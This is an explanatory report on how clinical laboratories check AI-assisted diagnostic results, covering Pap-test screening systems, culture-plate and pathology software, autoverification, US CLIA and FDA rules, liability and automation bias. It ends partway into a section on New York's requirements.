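# Human verification of AI-assisted diagnosis in clinical laboratories

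## How a laboratory result is produced, and where AI and the human check come in

Clinical laboratories examine blood, urine, cells and tissue so that doctors can diagnose and treat patients. Artificial intelligence (AI) software now does part of that work. It picks out cells on a slide, marks tissue that may contain cancer, reads culture plates and screens results for errors. In human verification, a qualified person confirms an individual patient's result before it goes to the patient's doctor. Laboratories have long skipped this step for many routine results, using computer rules to release them without anyone looking at them, which is called autoverification. When a person does check a result, how much of the specimen they see varies considerably between tests.

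### One specimen, from the vial to the report

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) divides testing into three phases. The preanalytic phase runs from the reason for ordering a test to the moment the laboratory receives the specimen and logs it in. The analytic phase covers preparation and testing, and the postanalytic phase covers what follows. The CDC counts the laboratory's own interpretation and reporting as analytic, but *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment* (Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad, 2026), a review of AI in clinical chemistry, puts result verification, reporting and interpretation in the postanalytic phase. The review's division is more useful for this subject because it separates the check on a result from the measurement.

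A Pap test, for example, looks for cancer and its precursors among cells from the cervix. A doctor or nurse collects the cells in a vial and sends it to the laboratory with a request form, and the laboratory gives the specimen a number. The CDC's *Essential Steps of the Preanalytic System Infographic* identifies this first phase as the one where the most diagnostic errors can occur. If somebody swaps two vials in this phase, everyone who later examines the cells may read them correctly but attribute them to the wrong woman.

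The FDA's *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation for Genius Digital Diagnostics System*, the US medical device regulator's assessment of a Hologic product, describes the next steps. Laboratory staff make a slide from the vial, stain it and load it into a scanner. The scan has more than six billion pixels and shows 5,000 to 100,000 cells. A neural network then selects the objects most likely to matter and arranges them in a gallery of five rows of six images, with six more per row available on request. A cytologist, a specialist in examining cells, must review the whole gallery and can zoom into any other part of the slide image. If doubt remains, the cytologist goes back to the glass slide and examines it under a microscope.

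Abnormal cases go to a pathologist, a doctor who diagnoses disease from cells and tissue. The pathologist does the final review and signs the report, a step called sign-out. In Hologic's study, slides that the cytologist read as negative did not go to a pathologist, so the cytologist's review was the last one for those women.

The laboratory director probably never sees the slide. But under the US Code of Federal Regulations, the director of a laboratory that does complex tests is responsible for all three phases, even after delegating the work. The director must also state in writing, for each person's duties, whether a supervisor or the director has to review results before the laboratory reports them. One person may direct up to five laboratories and need only be on site once every six months. So the director's part in human verification is mostly to decide who checks what. In blood chemistry,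 a technologist usually runs the test and reports the result, and a pathologist may have no part in it.

### What the AI does along the way

In the Pap test, the algorithm locates and sorts cells before the cytologist reviews them. The cytologist approves every result, but starts from a gallery of thirty images that the algorithm chose from perhaps tens of thousands of cells. If the algorithm leaves the only malignant cluster out of the gallery, the cytologist has to find it by searching the rest of the slide, with nothing on the screen to prompt the search.

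Software that flags suspicious areas can instead run after a pathologist has read the slides. FDA (2025) cleared Galen Second Read, from the company Ibex Medical Analytics, for prostate needle biopsies that a pathologist has already called benign. The program scores each slide. If the score passes a fixed threshold, the program flags the slide and lays a heatmap over the tissue likely to contain cancer. The pathologist then reopens the slide and changes the diagnosis, rejects the flag, or seeks more information. The program produces no further output for slides below the threshold. It can catch a missed cancer but not a benign biopsy wrongly called malignant, because it only checks biopsies that the pathologist called benign.

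Other AI programs measure features of a sample, such as the share of its cells that are tumour cells. Laboratories need this estimate before testing a lung tumour for mutations, because a mutation is easy to miss when there are too few tumour cells. *Tumor Cell Proportion Assessment in Advanced Non-Squamous Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer* reports the ASTRAL study in Japan, which compared estimates from local pathologists, an algorithm and a central committee of pathologists. The study measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient, on which 1 means perfect agreement. Agreement with the committee was 0.588 for local pathologists and 0.652 for the algorithm, but the confidence intervals overlap, so the algorithm's lead is uncertain. Agreement between the algorithm and the local pathologists was only 0.465. This complicates the design of a human check, because a local pathologist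 who changes the algorithm's estimate may well move it further from the committee's.

*Evaluating Cellularity Estimation Methods* compared AI counts and pathologists' estimates by eye with a true count, obtained by labelling every cell in selected regions. The AI counts were closer to the true count. The errors of the two methods correlated only weakly, which is a reason to look at both figures rather than let one overwrite the other.

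AI can screen out negative urine cultures. A technologist spreads urine on a plate of nutrient jelly, incubates it and looks for bacterial colonies. Most plates grow nothing of clinical interest, but reading them takes up skilled staff's time. According to a device summary on the website of Innolitics, a consultancy for medical device makers, the APAS Independence instrument photographs the plates and sorts them into positive, review, negative and indeterminate. The instrument screens out samples without growth, and a microbiologist examines all the other plates, according to a second Innolitics summary.

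Copan's PhenoMATRIX, which the FDA cleared in January 2026 (FDA, 2026), also sorts images of culture plates. However, a trained microbiologist must review every image, including those of negative plates, before the laboratory settles on any result. Laboratories therefore handle negative plates quite differently with the two instruments, although both do much the same task.

Later in the process, AI can check finished results before release. Conventional autoverification uses fixed limits and similar rules, whereas a learned model can assess many results together. Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad describe a system that Zhu and colleagues developed on 6,382 biochemistry reports, each with 38 laboratory variables plus the patient's demographic details. In double-blind operational testing, 88.14% of reports passed, which would leave about one in eight for staff to review. The median time to a result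 fell from 89 to 68 minutes. The false-negative rate was 0.62%, but a laboratory considering the system would want to know the denominator, because 0.62% of all reports would mean far more bad releases than 0.62% of the faulty ones.

*Artificial intelligence in clinical thrombosis and hemostasis* describes a narrower kind of check, a neural network built by Zhou and colleagues that uses 22 routine blood-count items to detect sample mix-ups. With data from 423,290 test results, it reached 93.1% accuracy and outperformed older statistical methods.

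Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can draft the interpretive comment that accompanies the numbers. In work summarised by Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad, D'Urso and colleagues gave 100 reports from three Italian laboratories to a system based on the model Claude and instructed it to explain the data without offering a diagnosis. Three specialists found no technical errors or invented statements. In a smaller comparison on 25 reports, Claude 3 Opus scored 100%, GPT-4 93.2% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 91.5%. Newer models have since replaced all three, so the ranking is out of date.

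Liu and colleagues then tested five models on 120 real urinalysis reports from patients with kidney disease. Several did well overall, but invented statements appeared again, along with problems handling analyser-specific details. Checking a drafted comment takes longer than checking a flag on a slide, because the reviewer has to compare each sentence with the underlying data and also notice what the draft leaves out.

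### Approving each result, or supervising the system

These examples put people in two different roles. The cytologist using the Genius gallery and the microbiologist using PhenoMATRIX approve each result. With APAS, or a system like that of Zhu and colleagues, people set the criteria, handle the results the system holds back and monitor its overall behaviour. The other results from these systems leave the laboratory without anyone having looked at them. "A human in the loop" could describe either role, so readers can't tell from the phrase whether a person checked each result.

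People in these roles can catch different errors. A microbiologist who opens every plate image may see colonies that the software missed. A supervisor who receives only the exceptions will not see a plate that the instrument wrongly cleared, and will learn of the error through an audit, a repeat specimen or a phone call from the ward. However, approving each result is vulnerable to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

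For a supervised system, Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad want developers to report the rates of false holds and false releases separately. A false hold delays a sound result and takes up staff time, while a false release may give a doctor a wrong result. A single overall accuracy figure hides the balance between these errors, and whoever sets the threshold is choosing that balance, even if no one has written it down.

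### Three things that go by similar names

Validating a test, verifying its performance and verifying a patient's result are easy to confuse, and the Pap system involves all three. Hologic validated Genius by comparing it with ordinary microscopy on 1,960 slides at four sites, to establish that it works well enough for its intended use. A laboratory that buys the system then has to verify its performance by showing that it works locally as the maker states. The cytologist verifies a result by confirming what one woman's slide shows, and only this is human verification in the sense of a check on a patient's result.

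In the United States, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Standard* on performance specifications governs the middle step. A laboratory that introduces an unmodified, FDA-cleared or approved test must show, before reporting patient results, that it can match the manufacturer's figures for accuracy, precision and reportable range (the span of values over which the test gives dependable readings). A laboratory that modifies a cleared test or designs its own cannot rely on the manufacturer's figures. It must validate the test by establishing its performance, including its normal values and any other characteristic the test requires.

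Hologic's own results show why a laboratory cannot skip its local step. Across the four sites, readers detected 91.7% of abnormal slides with Genius and 90.1% with the microscope alone. But with Genius, the rate rose from 87.8% to 93.4% at the first site and fell from 93.2% to 87.7% at the second, although both used the same software. A laboratory resembling the second site would have detected more abnormal slides with the microscope alone, and it could not have learned this from the published average.

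Professional usage is looser than these definitions. The Association for Diagnostics & Laboratory Medicine, a US professional body, writes in *Advancing laboratory medicine through consistent data and responsible oversight* that laboratories must "validate" new test systems, although the regulation uses "verification" for a cleared test. Software engineers use "verification and validation" to mean testing whether a program meets its specification. Laboratory staff may therefore need to ask which of these meanings a vendor or colleague intends when calling an algorithm "verified".

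### Sensitivity, specificity and prevalence

Sensitivity is the share of truly abnormal cases that a test or reader classifies as abnormal, and specificity is the share of truly normal cases classified as normal. Both are measured against a reference standard, the best available determination of the true answer. In Hologic's study, an expert panel set that standard by adjudicating each slide. Three teams read each of the 1,960 slides, for a total of 5,880 readings. The table gives the FDA's counts for readings with Genius, where "abnormal" means the mildest category of atypical cells or anything worse.

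| Panel's answer | Read as abnormal or unreadable | Read as normal | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Abnormal | 1,950 | 177 | 2,127 |
| Normal | 339 | 3,414 | 3,753 |
| Total | 2,289 | 3,591 | 5,880 |

Sensitivity is 91.7% (1,950 of 2,127) and specificity is 91.0% (3,414 of 3,753). These figures measure the readers and the software working together, so they do not show how accurate the algorithm is alone or how many of its errors the readers corrected.

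Prevalence, the share of cases that are truly abnormal, was 36% in this study. This is far higher than a screening laboratory would normally see, because a study needs many abnormal slides to measure sensitivity. Of the 2,289 abnormal readings in the first column, 1,950 were correct, so the positive predictive value, the share of abnormal readings that are correct, was 85%.

Suppose a laboratory reads 10,000 slides, 5% of them abnormal, and sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Readers would find about 458 of the 500 abnormal slides and miss 42. They would also call about 858 normal slides abnormal. An abnormal reading would then be correct only 35% of the time, even though neither the readers nor the software had got worse. A normal reading would be correct 99.5% of the time, so a reviewer checking normal readings would encounter a missed abnormality about once in every 200 slides.

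The effect is stronger for rare events such as swapped blood tubes. If one sample in 1,000 is swapped, and a detector like the one from Zhou and colleagues is right 93.1% of the time on both sound and swapped samples, it would raise about 69 false alarms for each real mix-up. Graham and colleagues, also covered by Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad, tested this kind of detector on blood counts from mostly young patients and estimated its positive predictive value at a realistically low rate of mix-ups. The estimates ranged from 0.67 to 0.01, depending on the alarm threshold. At 0.01, staff would have to investigate a hundred alarms to find one swapped tube.

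## Why regulators and professional bodies want a person to confirm the result

Laboratories have used computer rules to release routine results for years, so requiring a person to confirm AI-assisted results needs some justification. Regulators and professional bodies give several reasons, not all of which call for the same kind of check. A pathologist's signature establishes who is responsible for a diagnosis even if the pathologist never catches an error, but when the check is meant to catch errors, a reviewer who never catches any only delays the result.

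### Someone has to answer for the diagnosis

The College of American Pathologists (CAP), the world's largest organisation of board-certified pathologists, told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives in its *Statement for the Record* (2025): "AI tools make predictions. Pathologists make diagnoses." CAP accepts that software can add information to a report, but argues that it cannot make a diagnosis or be responsible for a patient's care, so a licensed physician has to review and approve the report. CAP repeated the line to another House subcommittee in February 2026, according to its magazine, *CAP Today* (2026).

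An algorithm may give a prostate biopsy a high score for cancer, for example, but a pathologist decides on the diagnosis and signs the report. If the diagnosis is wrong, a licensing board can discipline the pathologist and the patient can sue them. The software itself can't be disciplined or sued, although the patient may be able to sue its maker.

A human check serves this purpose only if the record shows who approved the result and that person had the authority to change it. The person does not have to be good at catching the algorithm's mistakes.

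This is a weaker argument for looking at every result. In the United States, the laboratory director is already responsible for results that nobody looked at, including autoverified ones. CAP's claim is about reports that combine tests, specimens and history into a diagnosis, which a potassium level or a negative urine culture doesn't really do.

### The algorithm sees only part of the case

A pathologist can read a slide alongside the patient's history and other test results, whereas many algorithms use only the image. *Position statement on Digital Pathology and Artificial Intelligence* (2023), from the UK's Royal College of Pathologists, states that combining this information into a full diagnostic report "requires a human expert". CAP agrees, and warns that makers design commercial pathology AI to flag anything that might matter, so a pathologist who simply accepted the flags would diagnose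 too much disease.

Radiotherapy, for example, can leave cells of the cervix looking abnormal long after treatment. An algorithm that analyzes only the slide may well include those cells in its gallery, and a cytologist who knows about the treatment will read them differently from one who doesn't. This check therefore depends on the history reaching the cytologist, who has only the slide to go on if the request form lists just "Pap test".

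Even a well-informed reviewer may give the patient's history too little weight. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, cites experiments on simulated court decisions in which judges, law students and members of the public gave risk more weight relative to other considerations when they saw a risk score. A heatmap over a biopsy could plausibly have a similar effect on a pathologist.

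A reviewer's wider knowledge of the case may also become a weaker reason for human confirmation as algorithms take in more data. Le Quesne (2026) writes in *Artificial intelligence in pathology research* that many pathologists expect AI to guide treatment from tissue images, perhaps combined with radiology and the patient's whole biochemical and molecular history. An algorithm with all of that data might have more information about the case than the person checking its result.

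### Unfamiliar specimens

An algorithm can fail when specimens differ from those in its training data. The College of American Pathologists warned in *The role of artificial intelligence and machine learning in the clinical laboratory* (2024), a statement to a US government advisory committee, that a system that once worked well can lose accuracy when the mix of patients, the sample preparation or the available therapies change. Slides also vary with the laboratory that stains them and the scanner that photographs them.

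The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes an algorithm for finding pneumonia on X-rays that did well at the hospital where its makers developed it but failed at others, because it had learned features of the first hospital's physical environment. In a pathology laboratory, a person may notice a folded tissue section or an unusually pale stain and discount the algorithm's score.

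Human confirmation protects patients only if reviewers catch the AI's errors, and experiments are needed to find out whether they do. Nicholson Price, a law professor who studies medical AI, told Michigan Law that clinicians "often aren't great at catching AI errors". They lack time, and they learn to defer to a machine that is usually right. Le Quesne, a pathologist, doubts he would have become as good a diagnostician if a tool had given him an accurate list of possible diagnoses for every case in training. He imagines a "lucky last generation" able to spot the machine's mistakes, though he adds that the machine may no longer make any by the time they retire.

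A reviewer may also be unable to detect a failure from any single case. If a new stain cut the sensitivity of a Pap system and its readers from 92% to 87%, a laboratory with 500 abnormal slides a year would miss 25 more of them. A cytologist working through 10,000 slides would have little chance of noticing the drop, which only monitoring across many cases would reveal.

### Models that laboratories cannot inspect

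In its 2024 statement, CAP also noted that machine-learning software is often a "black box" that does not reveal the patterns it relies on. Because of this and the risk of drift, CAP wanted frequent mandatory review of results and strict delta checks, which compare a patient's result with their earlier ones. In a letter to the US health department, CAP later listed poor understanding of how developers train their models among the biggest barriers to using AI (College of American Pathologists, 2026). FDA guidance similarly emphasises giving clinicians enough information to review the basis for each recommendation, according to the Regulatory Review.

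A human check can make up for an opaque model if the reviewer has another way to reach the answer. A pathologist can confirm that a biopsy contains cancer by looking at the tissue, without knowing how the network works. But Le Quesne reports that AI can now infer the DNA mutations behind some cancers from ordinary stained slides, a task he describes as beyond the human expert. Unless the laboratory also runs a DNA test, the pathologist has nothing to compare such a result with, so their signature would confirm very little.

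More openness from developers would help laboratories choose and validate a model, but it might not help the person reviewing a case. Green cites studies in which explanations led people to trust an algorithm more even when it was wrong, and one in which transparency made people worse at detecting an algorithm's errors.

### What patients expect

A contributor to The Pathologist, a trade magazine, argued in September 2026 that patients trust the specialist who signs the report, even though pathologists mostly work out of sight. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The Royal College cites research suggesting that patients strongly support AI in healthcare if it improves quality and gives doctors more time with them. *AI in healthcare*, a briefing by the law firm Bevan Brittan, reports a King's College London study from May 2026 that found the public split over AI in National Health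 Service (NHS) clinical decisions, with about two in five in favour. Neither finding shows how much patients value a check on each laboratory result.

If a laboratory relies on patients' trust, its check should resemble the one they imagine. A woman who hears that a cytologist reviewed her Pap test probably pictures somebody examining her whole slide. She might be surprised to learn that the cytologist started with thirty images that an algorithm picked, and may not have looked at the rest of the slide.

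### Who is liable when the AI is wrong

CAP wants pathologists to make the final decision on a diagnosis, but in its February 2026 letter it argued that developers should share liability for harm, because they know how they designed their tools. It was most concerned about adaptive tools, which keep updating after a laboratory installs them. These tools can drift from the purpose the laboratory validated them for, and their updates can disrupt connected instruments and software. CAP also expects shared liability to make physicians more willing to use AI.

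The two positions are compatible as long as it is possible to tell whose error caused the harm. A pathologist who signs "benign" over an obvious tumour has misread the slide, whatever the software showed. But no pathologist could know about an unannounced update that raised the software's threshold for flagging.

Many cases will fall in between. *Closing the AI liability gap* (2026), by Medical Protection, a UK organisation that defends doctors against claims, gives a hypothetical example. An AI screens a chest X-ray and highlights nothing. A radiologist, reassured, reports no significant abnormality, and the patient later dies of lung cancer. Medical Protection would hold both the radiologist and the developer liable. The same could happen in a laboratory if a pathologist judged a biopsy benign and was reassured when a second-read program did not flag it.

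*Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) explains that under current UK law, a patient would find it easier to sue a radiologist than the developer of the AI system. To sue the developer under product liability law, the patient has to prove a defect in an opaque system, and the main statute, from 1987, appears not to cover software supplied without hardware. A negligence claim against the clinician needs less evidence. The hospital usually pays as the employer, but only because the clinician was at fault.

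Medical Protection wants AI makers to be strictly liable, meaning they would pay for harm from a defective product even if they had taken reasonable care. It points out that doctors are exposed to negligence claims whether they reject good advice or accept bad advice. The UK health department promised to review the proposals and said that NHS Resolution was drafting guidance on AI liability, according to Healthcare Management's *Clinicians 'unfairly exposed' to costly AI negligence claims*.

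### The professions have a stake in the answer

These bodies represent the people who check the results or who face the claims. In its letter, CAP asks the government to pay for AI separately from physicians' fees, so that the cost of AI does not push those fees down. It also recommends its own accreditation and proficiency testing programmes as a model for overseeing AI. Le Quesne acknowledges that his colleagues do not want to think they are "replaceable by some algorithm".

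CAP replies that an algorithm's performance depends on local data, so local pathologists are best placed to evaluate it. Hologic's results support this, since they improved at one site and worsened at another with the same software. CAP also denies that AI replaces physicians' work. It expects AI to find additional conditions, leading to more tests and consultations.

The point about local data is a good reason for pathologists to choose, test and monitor an algorithm, but it does not show that they should approve each result. The Royal College was more cautious in its 2023 statement, saying only that successful use "in the short term may involve" a human in the loop. It also looked forward to AI relieving pathologists of repetitive work such as searching lymph nodes for cancer. That position may change, since the Royal College of Pathologists (2026) was consulting its members for a new statement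 in March 2026.

### Oversight rules can make a bad algorithm look safe

Green surveyed 41 policy documents on government algorithms, many of them used in sentencing, policing and child welfare. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machine, fourteen stressed human discretion and seven asked for "meaningful" human input. The policies rarely cited evidence that human oversight works, and Green concludes from the research that it mostly doesn't. People follow wrong outputs and also override correct ones, and training reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it.

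Green argues that an oversight rule can therefore do harm. It can make an agency comfortable adopting an algorithm it would otherwise have rejected, and it shifts the blame for failures to frontline staff. The equivalent in a laboratory would be buying a mediocre tumour detector because a pathologist checks everything anyway. He says that people who don't trust an algorithm without frequent human correction should improve it or stop using it.

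In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Crootof, Kaminski and Price describe a similar mistake, which they call the "MABA-MABA trap" after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers fall into it when they notice a weakness in an algorithm and add a human to compensate, without asking whether the human can do the job in that setting.

Laboratories have some advantages over courts. A pathologist can check an algorithm's result by looking at the tissue, while a judge has no way to check whether a defendant will reoffend. Laboratories also have to test an algorithm's performance before using it on patients, and Hologic's comparison with the microscope is close to the evidence Green wants. A laboratory does not meet his standard if it tests only the algorithm and assumes the reviewer will improve on it.

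Green would still keep people involved to some extent. He proposes that agencies justify each algorithm in writing, with evidence that people can oversee it, and then submit the justification for public approval. Where an algorithm is trustworthy and a decision needs little discretion, he would let the algorithm decide mostly alone, because too much human involvement could make the decisions worse. Screening out negative urine cultures comes close to meeting these conditions, but diagnosing an unusual tumour does not.

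### The nearest person takes the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines who takes the blame when automated systems fail. The term compares a human operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame for a failure despite having limited control over the system, and this protects the technology's reputation.

One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing, and one pushed forward while the other pulled back. Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but not yet on this aircraft. American news coverage still focused on the pilots.

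A cytologist who misses a malignant cluster that the algorithm left out of the gallery could end up in the same position. Anyone who reopens the slide after the patient develops cancer will know what to look for, so the miss will seem careless. The signature makes the cytologist responsible for the miss, though they may be the wrong person to hold responsible.

Elish writes about how the public perceives blame and does not try to settle legal liability. Her medical counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s while indicating to technicians that it had delivered no dose. Investigators had months to trace the fault to the software before the story reached the press, and the blame fell on the manufacturer. This suggests that laboratories should record what the algorithm showed the reviewer and which version was running.

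Lawton and colleagues also prefer a different design, in which the AI gives clinicians information, such as predictions or highlighted data, instead of a recommendation to accept or reject. Clinicians would still be liable, but for decisions they had made themselves.

### Staff time and delay

A laboratory that issues 10,000 biochemistry reports a day would need about 83 hours of staff time to check each one for 30 seconds. It would need about ten hours if staff checked only the one in eight that a system like that of Zhu and colleagues holds back. Checking every report would also make doctors and patients wait longer for results that are almost all correct.

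The pathology workforce also has severe gaps that AI is very unlikely to fill in the short term, according to the Royal College of Pathologists' *Position statement on artificial intelligence and digital pathology*. A mandatory check could be hardest to provide where AI would help most. For example, Price told Michigan Law that a tool that does an ophthalmologist's work doesn't help places without ophthalmologists if one has to double-check it.

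One reply is that laboratories can narrow the check. Price (2025), in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, doubts that final responsibility should always rest with the physician, but he expects people to stay in the loop for a long time. He wants hospitals and regulators to state exactly what the person is there to do, since confirming a result's accuracy and explaining it kindly to a patient are different jobs. In the longer term, he wants developers to test AI with minimal clinician oversight and experts to audit random samples of its output. Such audits cost far less than reviewing every result and can reveal a pattern of errors, but some doctors may already have acted on wrong results by then.

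## Which rules apply in the United States

No single US rule requires a person to confirm every AI-assisted laboratory result. Federal laboratory regulations require confirmation for some specimens and leave the decision to the laboratory director for most others. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can add a requirement when it authorises a product, and states can add their own. A laboratory should start with the federal laboratory regulations, because they apply even to algorithms the FDA has never reviewed.

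### Human examination under CLIA

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) administers these regulations, which implement the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA). The part on testing, published online in eCFR's *Analytic Systems*, doesn't mention AI, but it requires people to perform several duties that an algorithm can't take over. These duties vary with the specimen.

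| Type of result | What a person must do before release | Who |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue biopsy | Examine the tissue, make the diagnosis and sign the report | Usually a pathologist |
| Cells from outside the female genital tract | Review every preparation and sign the report | Technical supervisor |
| Pap test read as abnormal or reactive | Confirm every slide and sign the report | Technical supervisor |
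| Pap test read as negative | Re-examine at least 10% of cases | Technical supervisor, general supervisor or experienced cytologist |
| Blood chemistry, blood counts, cultures | No general duty to look at each result | Laboratory director decides |

A technical supervisor oversees the scientific work in one specialty. In cytology, this person is usually a pathologist. The 10% re-examination covers Pap tests that a cytologist, not a pathologist, read as negative.

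The tissue rule, section 493.1273, comes closer than anything else in federal law to a general requirement for human verification. A qualified person must sign each tissue report. If a computer generates the report with an electronic signature, the person who "performed the examination and made the diagnosis" must authorise it, so software can't sign out a biopsy, however accurate it is.

But the section doesn't define an examination. A pathologist who studies every fragment of a prostate biopsy and then looks at the software's heatmap has clearly performed one. Another pathologist might view only the spot the software marked, agree that it is cancer and sign the report. That is probably an examination too, and the regulation gives an inspector little basis to object that the other fragments went unviewed. The section also sets no quota of second readings and no daily limit on tissue slides,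 even when a laboratory uses AI to speed up its pathologists.

### The stricter rules for Pap tests

Section 493.1274, on cytology, limits how fast a person may screen slides. No one may screen more than 100 slides in 24 hours, or screen 100 in less than eight hours, which is an average of just under five minutes a slide. The 100-slide limit is an absolute maximum, and laboratories may not use it as a target. The technical supervisor must set an individual limit for each screener, based on how accurate that person's readings are when others check them, and reassess it at least every six months.

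Laboratories must finish re-examining the 10% of negative cases before they report those cases. In the earlier example of 10,000 Pap slides, readers would call about 8,700 slides negative, and 42 of those would be abnormal. A random tenth would contain about four of the 42. Laboratories must include patients at higher risk of cervical cancer in the sample, which should raise that number a little, but most of the women with a missed abnormality would still get a negative report. The re-examination is more useful for identifying readers who miss too many abnormalities.

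A laboratory that finds a high-grade precancer or a cancer must also re-examine any negative slides it still has from that patient's previous five years. If the laboratory uses an AI system and has kept the old image galleries, it can tell whether the algorithm left out the abnormal cells or the cytologist overlooked them.

One paragraph of the section requires laboratories that use "automated and semi-automated screening devices" to follow the manufacturer's instructions and still meet the other applicable requirements. It does not specify how to count slides that someone has only partly examined. According to CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*, the FDA, CMS and CAP had settled on a method by 2010. A slide counts as half if the reviewer sees nothing abnormal in the fields of view that the device selects, and as one and a half if the reviewer sees an abnormality and goes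 on to a full manual review.

So a cytologist could clear 200 slides in a day, at about 2.4 minutes each, if every one looked negative in the selected fields. If one slide in five needed a full review, the limit would fall to 142. This effectively lets laboratories use the device to screen slides faster, and it halves the time a person spends on a slide where the device may have missed something. The agreement predates gallery systems such as Genius, so a laboratory needs to check its own device's instructions for how to count slides.

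The regulation also requires staff to evaluate all cytology slides on the premises of a laboratory with a certificate for cytology, which made sense when slides were glass. CMS had allowed some remote review of digital images by choosing not to enforce the rule. In November 2025 the Association for Pathology Informatics and seven other organisations asked CMS to let this continue, in a letter titled *Continuation of Remote Digital Cytology Review under CLIA Enforcement Discretion*. In a related announcement, the association urged CMS to "reinstate" the policy, which suggests that it had already ended. A laboratory that wants a cytologist to review AI galleries from home should therefore check with CMS first whether this is currently allowed.

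### Everything else the laboratory reports

CLIA's rules for blood tests and cultures mostly address whether the laboratory's system works. Section 493.1281, for instance, requires the laboratory to have a way to identify results that look inconsistent with the patient's age, sex, diagnosis or other results. Either a technologist or a computer can do this.

Section 493.1291, on reports, is similar. In the 2011 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations, it requires "an adequate manual or electronic system" to carry results accurately and promptly from data entry to the final report. It doesn't require anyone to look at each result, so it allows autoverification.

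The rules are more specific about what a laboratory must do after an error. According to the Code of Federal Regulations, a laboratory that discovers an error in a reported result must promptly tell whoever ordered the test, issue a corrected report and keep both versions. If a software update makes an algorithm miss growth on 40 culture plates, the laboratory has to identify the 40 affected reports before it can correct them. The CLIA section on test records requires laboratories to record who did the testing but not which software version they used, so a laboratory that records only what CLIA requires may have trouble finding those reports.

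Section 493.1253, described earlier, requires a laboratory to verify or establish a new test's performance before using it on patients. The section refers throughout to the "test system" and doesn't mention a human reader. But Hologic's published figures came from cytologists using Genius, so results from the algorithm alone couldn't be compared with them. A laboratory that wants to show comparable accuracy has to test its own cytologists with the software.

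CLIA also requires daily controls, which are samples with a known answer. For tests with a yes-or-no result, the default is one positive and one negative control on each day of testing. It's not obvious how to apply this to an image algorithm. Unchanged software will give a stored image of a tumour the same score every day, even if the stain has faded or the scanner has gone out of focus. A physical control slide, stained and scanned with the patients' slides, would be a better test.

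### How the FDA can require a reader

CLIA regulates laboratories, and the FDA regulates products. Innolitics' *CMS Is Reopening the Boundary Between AI Medical-Device Software and Clinical Laboratories* (2026) points out that meeting one set of requirements doesn't satisfy the other. A company with FDA clearance for its algorithm may still have to ask whether running it counts as laboratory testing.

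The FDA authorises a device for an intended use, which is the maker's statement of what the device does, on which specimens and for whom. That statement and the accompanying instructions can require a person to review the device's output. For example, a cytologist must review the whole Genius gallery, and a microbiologist must look at every PhenoMATRIX image.

These conditions bind the laboratory as well as the manufacturer, because section 493.1252 of the CLIA regulations requires laboratories to follow the manufacturer's instructions. If a microbiology laboratory noticed that PhenoMATRIX was almost always right about negative plates and stopped reviewing them, it would have modified the test. It could no longer rely on the manufacturer's performance figures and would have to establish for itself how well the unreviewed version performs before using it on patients.

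In 2016 Congress excluded some decision-support software from the legal definition of a device, so it is not regulated as one. To qualify for the exclusion, the software must work with medical information about a patient and support a health professional's decision. The professional must be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the recommendation itself. The software must not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test instrument, or a pattern or signal from other data-gathering equipment.

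This last condition rules out most AI in pathology. A program that searches a slide image for tumour cells is a device even if a pathologist checks every output and understands exactly how the program reached it. In its January 2026 guidance on decision-support software, the FDA interprets some of the other conditions less strictly, but it still treats image-analysis software as a device.

A language model that drafts comments on finished blood results is more likely to fall outside device regulation than software that analyzes images or raw signals, because it works from reported numbers. Its legal status also depends on whether the draft shows which results led to each statement and gives the pathologist a real chance to check them. If it does, the software may be exempt, but if the pathologist can only accept or reject a conclusion, it probably isn't. A laboratory buying such a tool should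 ask whether the vendor considers it a device, since software that isn't a device has no FDA-reviewed performance figures.

### AI that a laboratory builds for itself

Many laboratories develop their own tests, known as laboratory-developed tests (LDTs). The FDA held for decades that these tests were medical devices, but mostly chose not to enforce its device rules on them. In May 2024 it issued a rule that would have phased in enforcement over four years. A federal court in Texas vacated the rule in March 2025. The FDA did not appeal, and that September it restored the earlier wording of its regulation.

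The Association for Molecular Pathology (AMP), which represents about 3,100 laboratory professionals, was one of the plaintiffs. In a letter to CMS, AMP (2026) writes that the court found these tests are not medical devices and that CLIA alone governs them at the federal level. AMP prefers the term "laboratory-developed procedure", which makes the tests sound more like a medical service and less like a product.

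A laboratory that trains its own tumour detector and uses it only on its own patients' tests does not need FDA authorisation. It must establish the detector's performance under section 493.1253, and the director must approve the procedure. Because the detector has no FDA-authorised intended use, no manufacturer's instructions require a human reader. If it works on biopsies, a pathologist must still examine the tissue and sign the report. If the laboratory instead builds an algorithm to read urine cultures, CLIA has no such requirement, and the director decides whether anyone looks at the plates. Software built in-house may therefore run with less human review than an FDA-authorised commercial product.

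This freedom has limits. Software that a company sells to laboratories is still a device, and a hospital that licensed its algorithm to other hospitals would be acting much like a company. The court was considering laboratory tests in general, so it is less clear how the ruling applies to an algorithm that only analyses images from another laboratory's scanner, which is arguably just software. That argument has become more important since CMS began asking whether such analysis counts as laboratory testing.

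### New York's extra requirements

Any laboratory that tests specimens collected in New York needs a state permit, wherever the laboratory is, so New York's standards affect many national laboratories. The state's Wadsworth Center publishes these standards.

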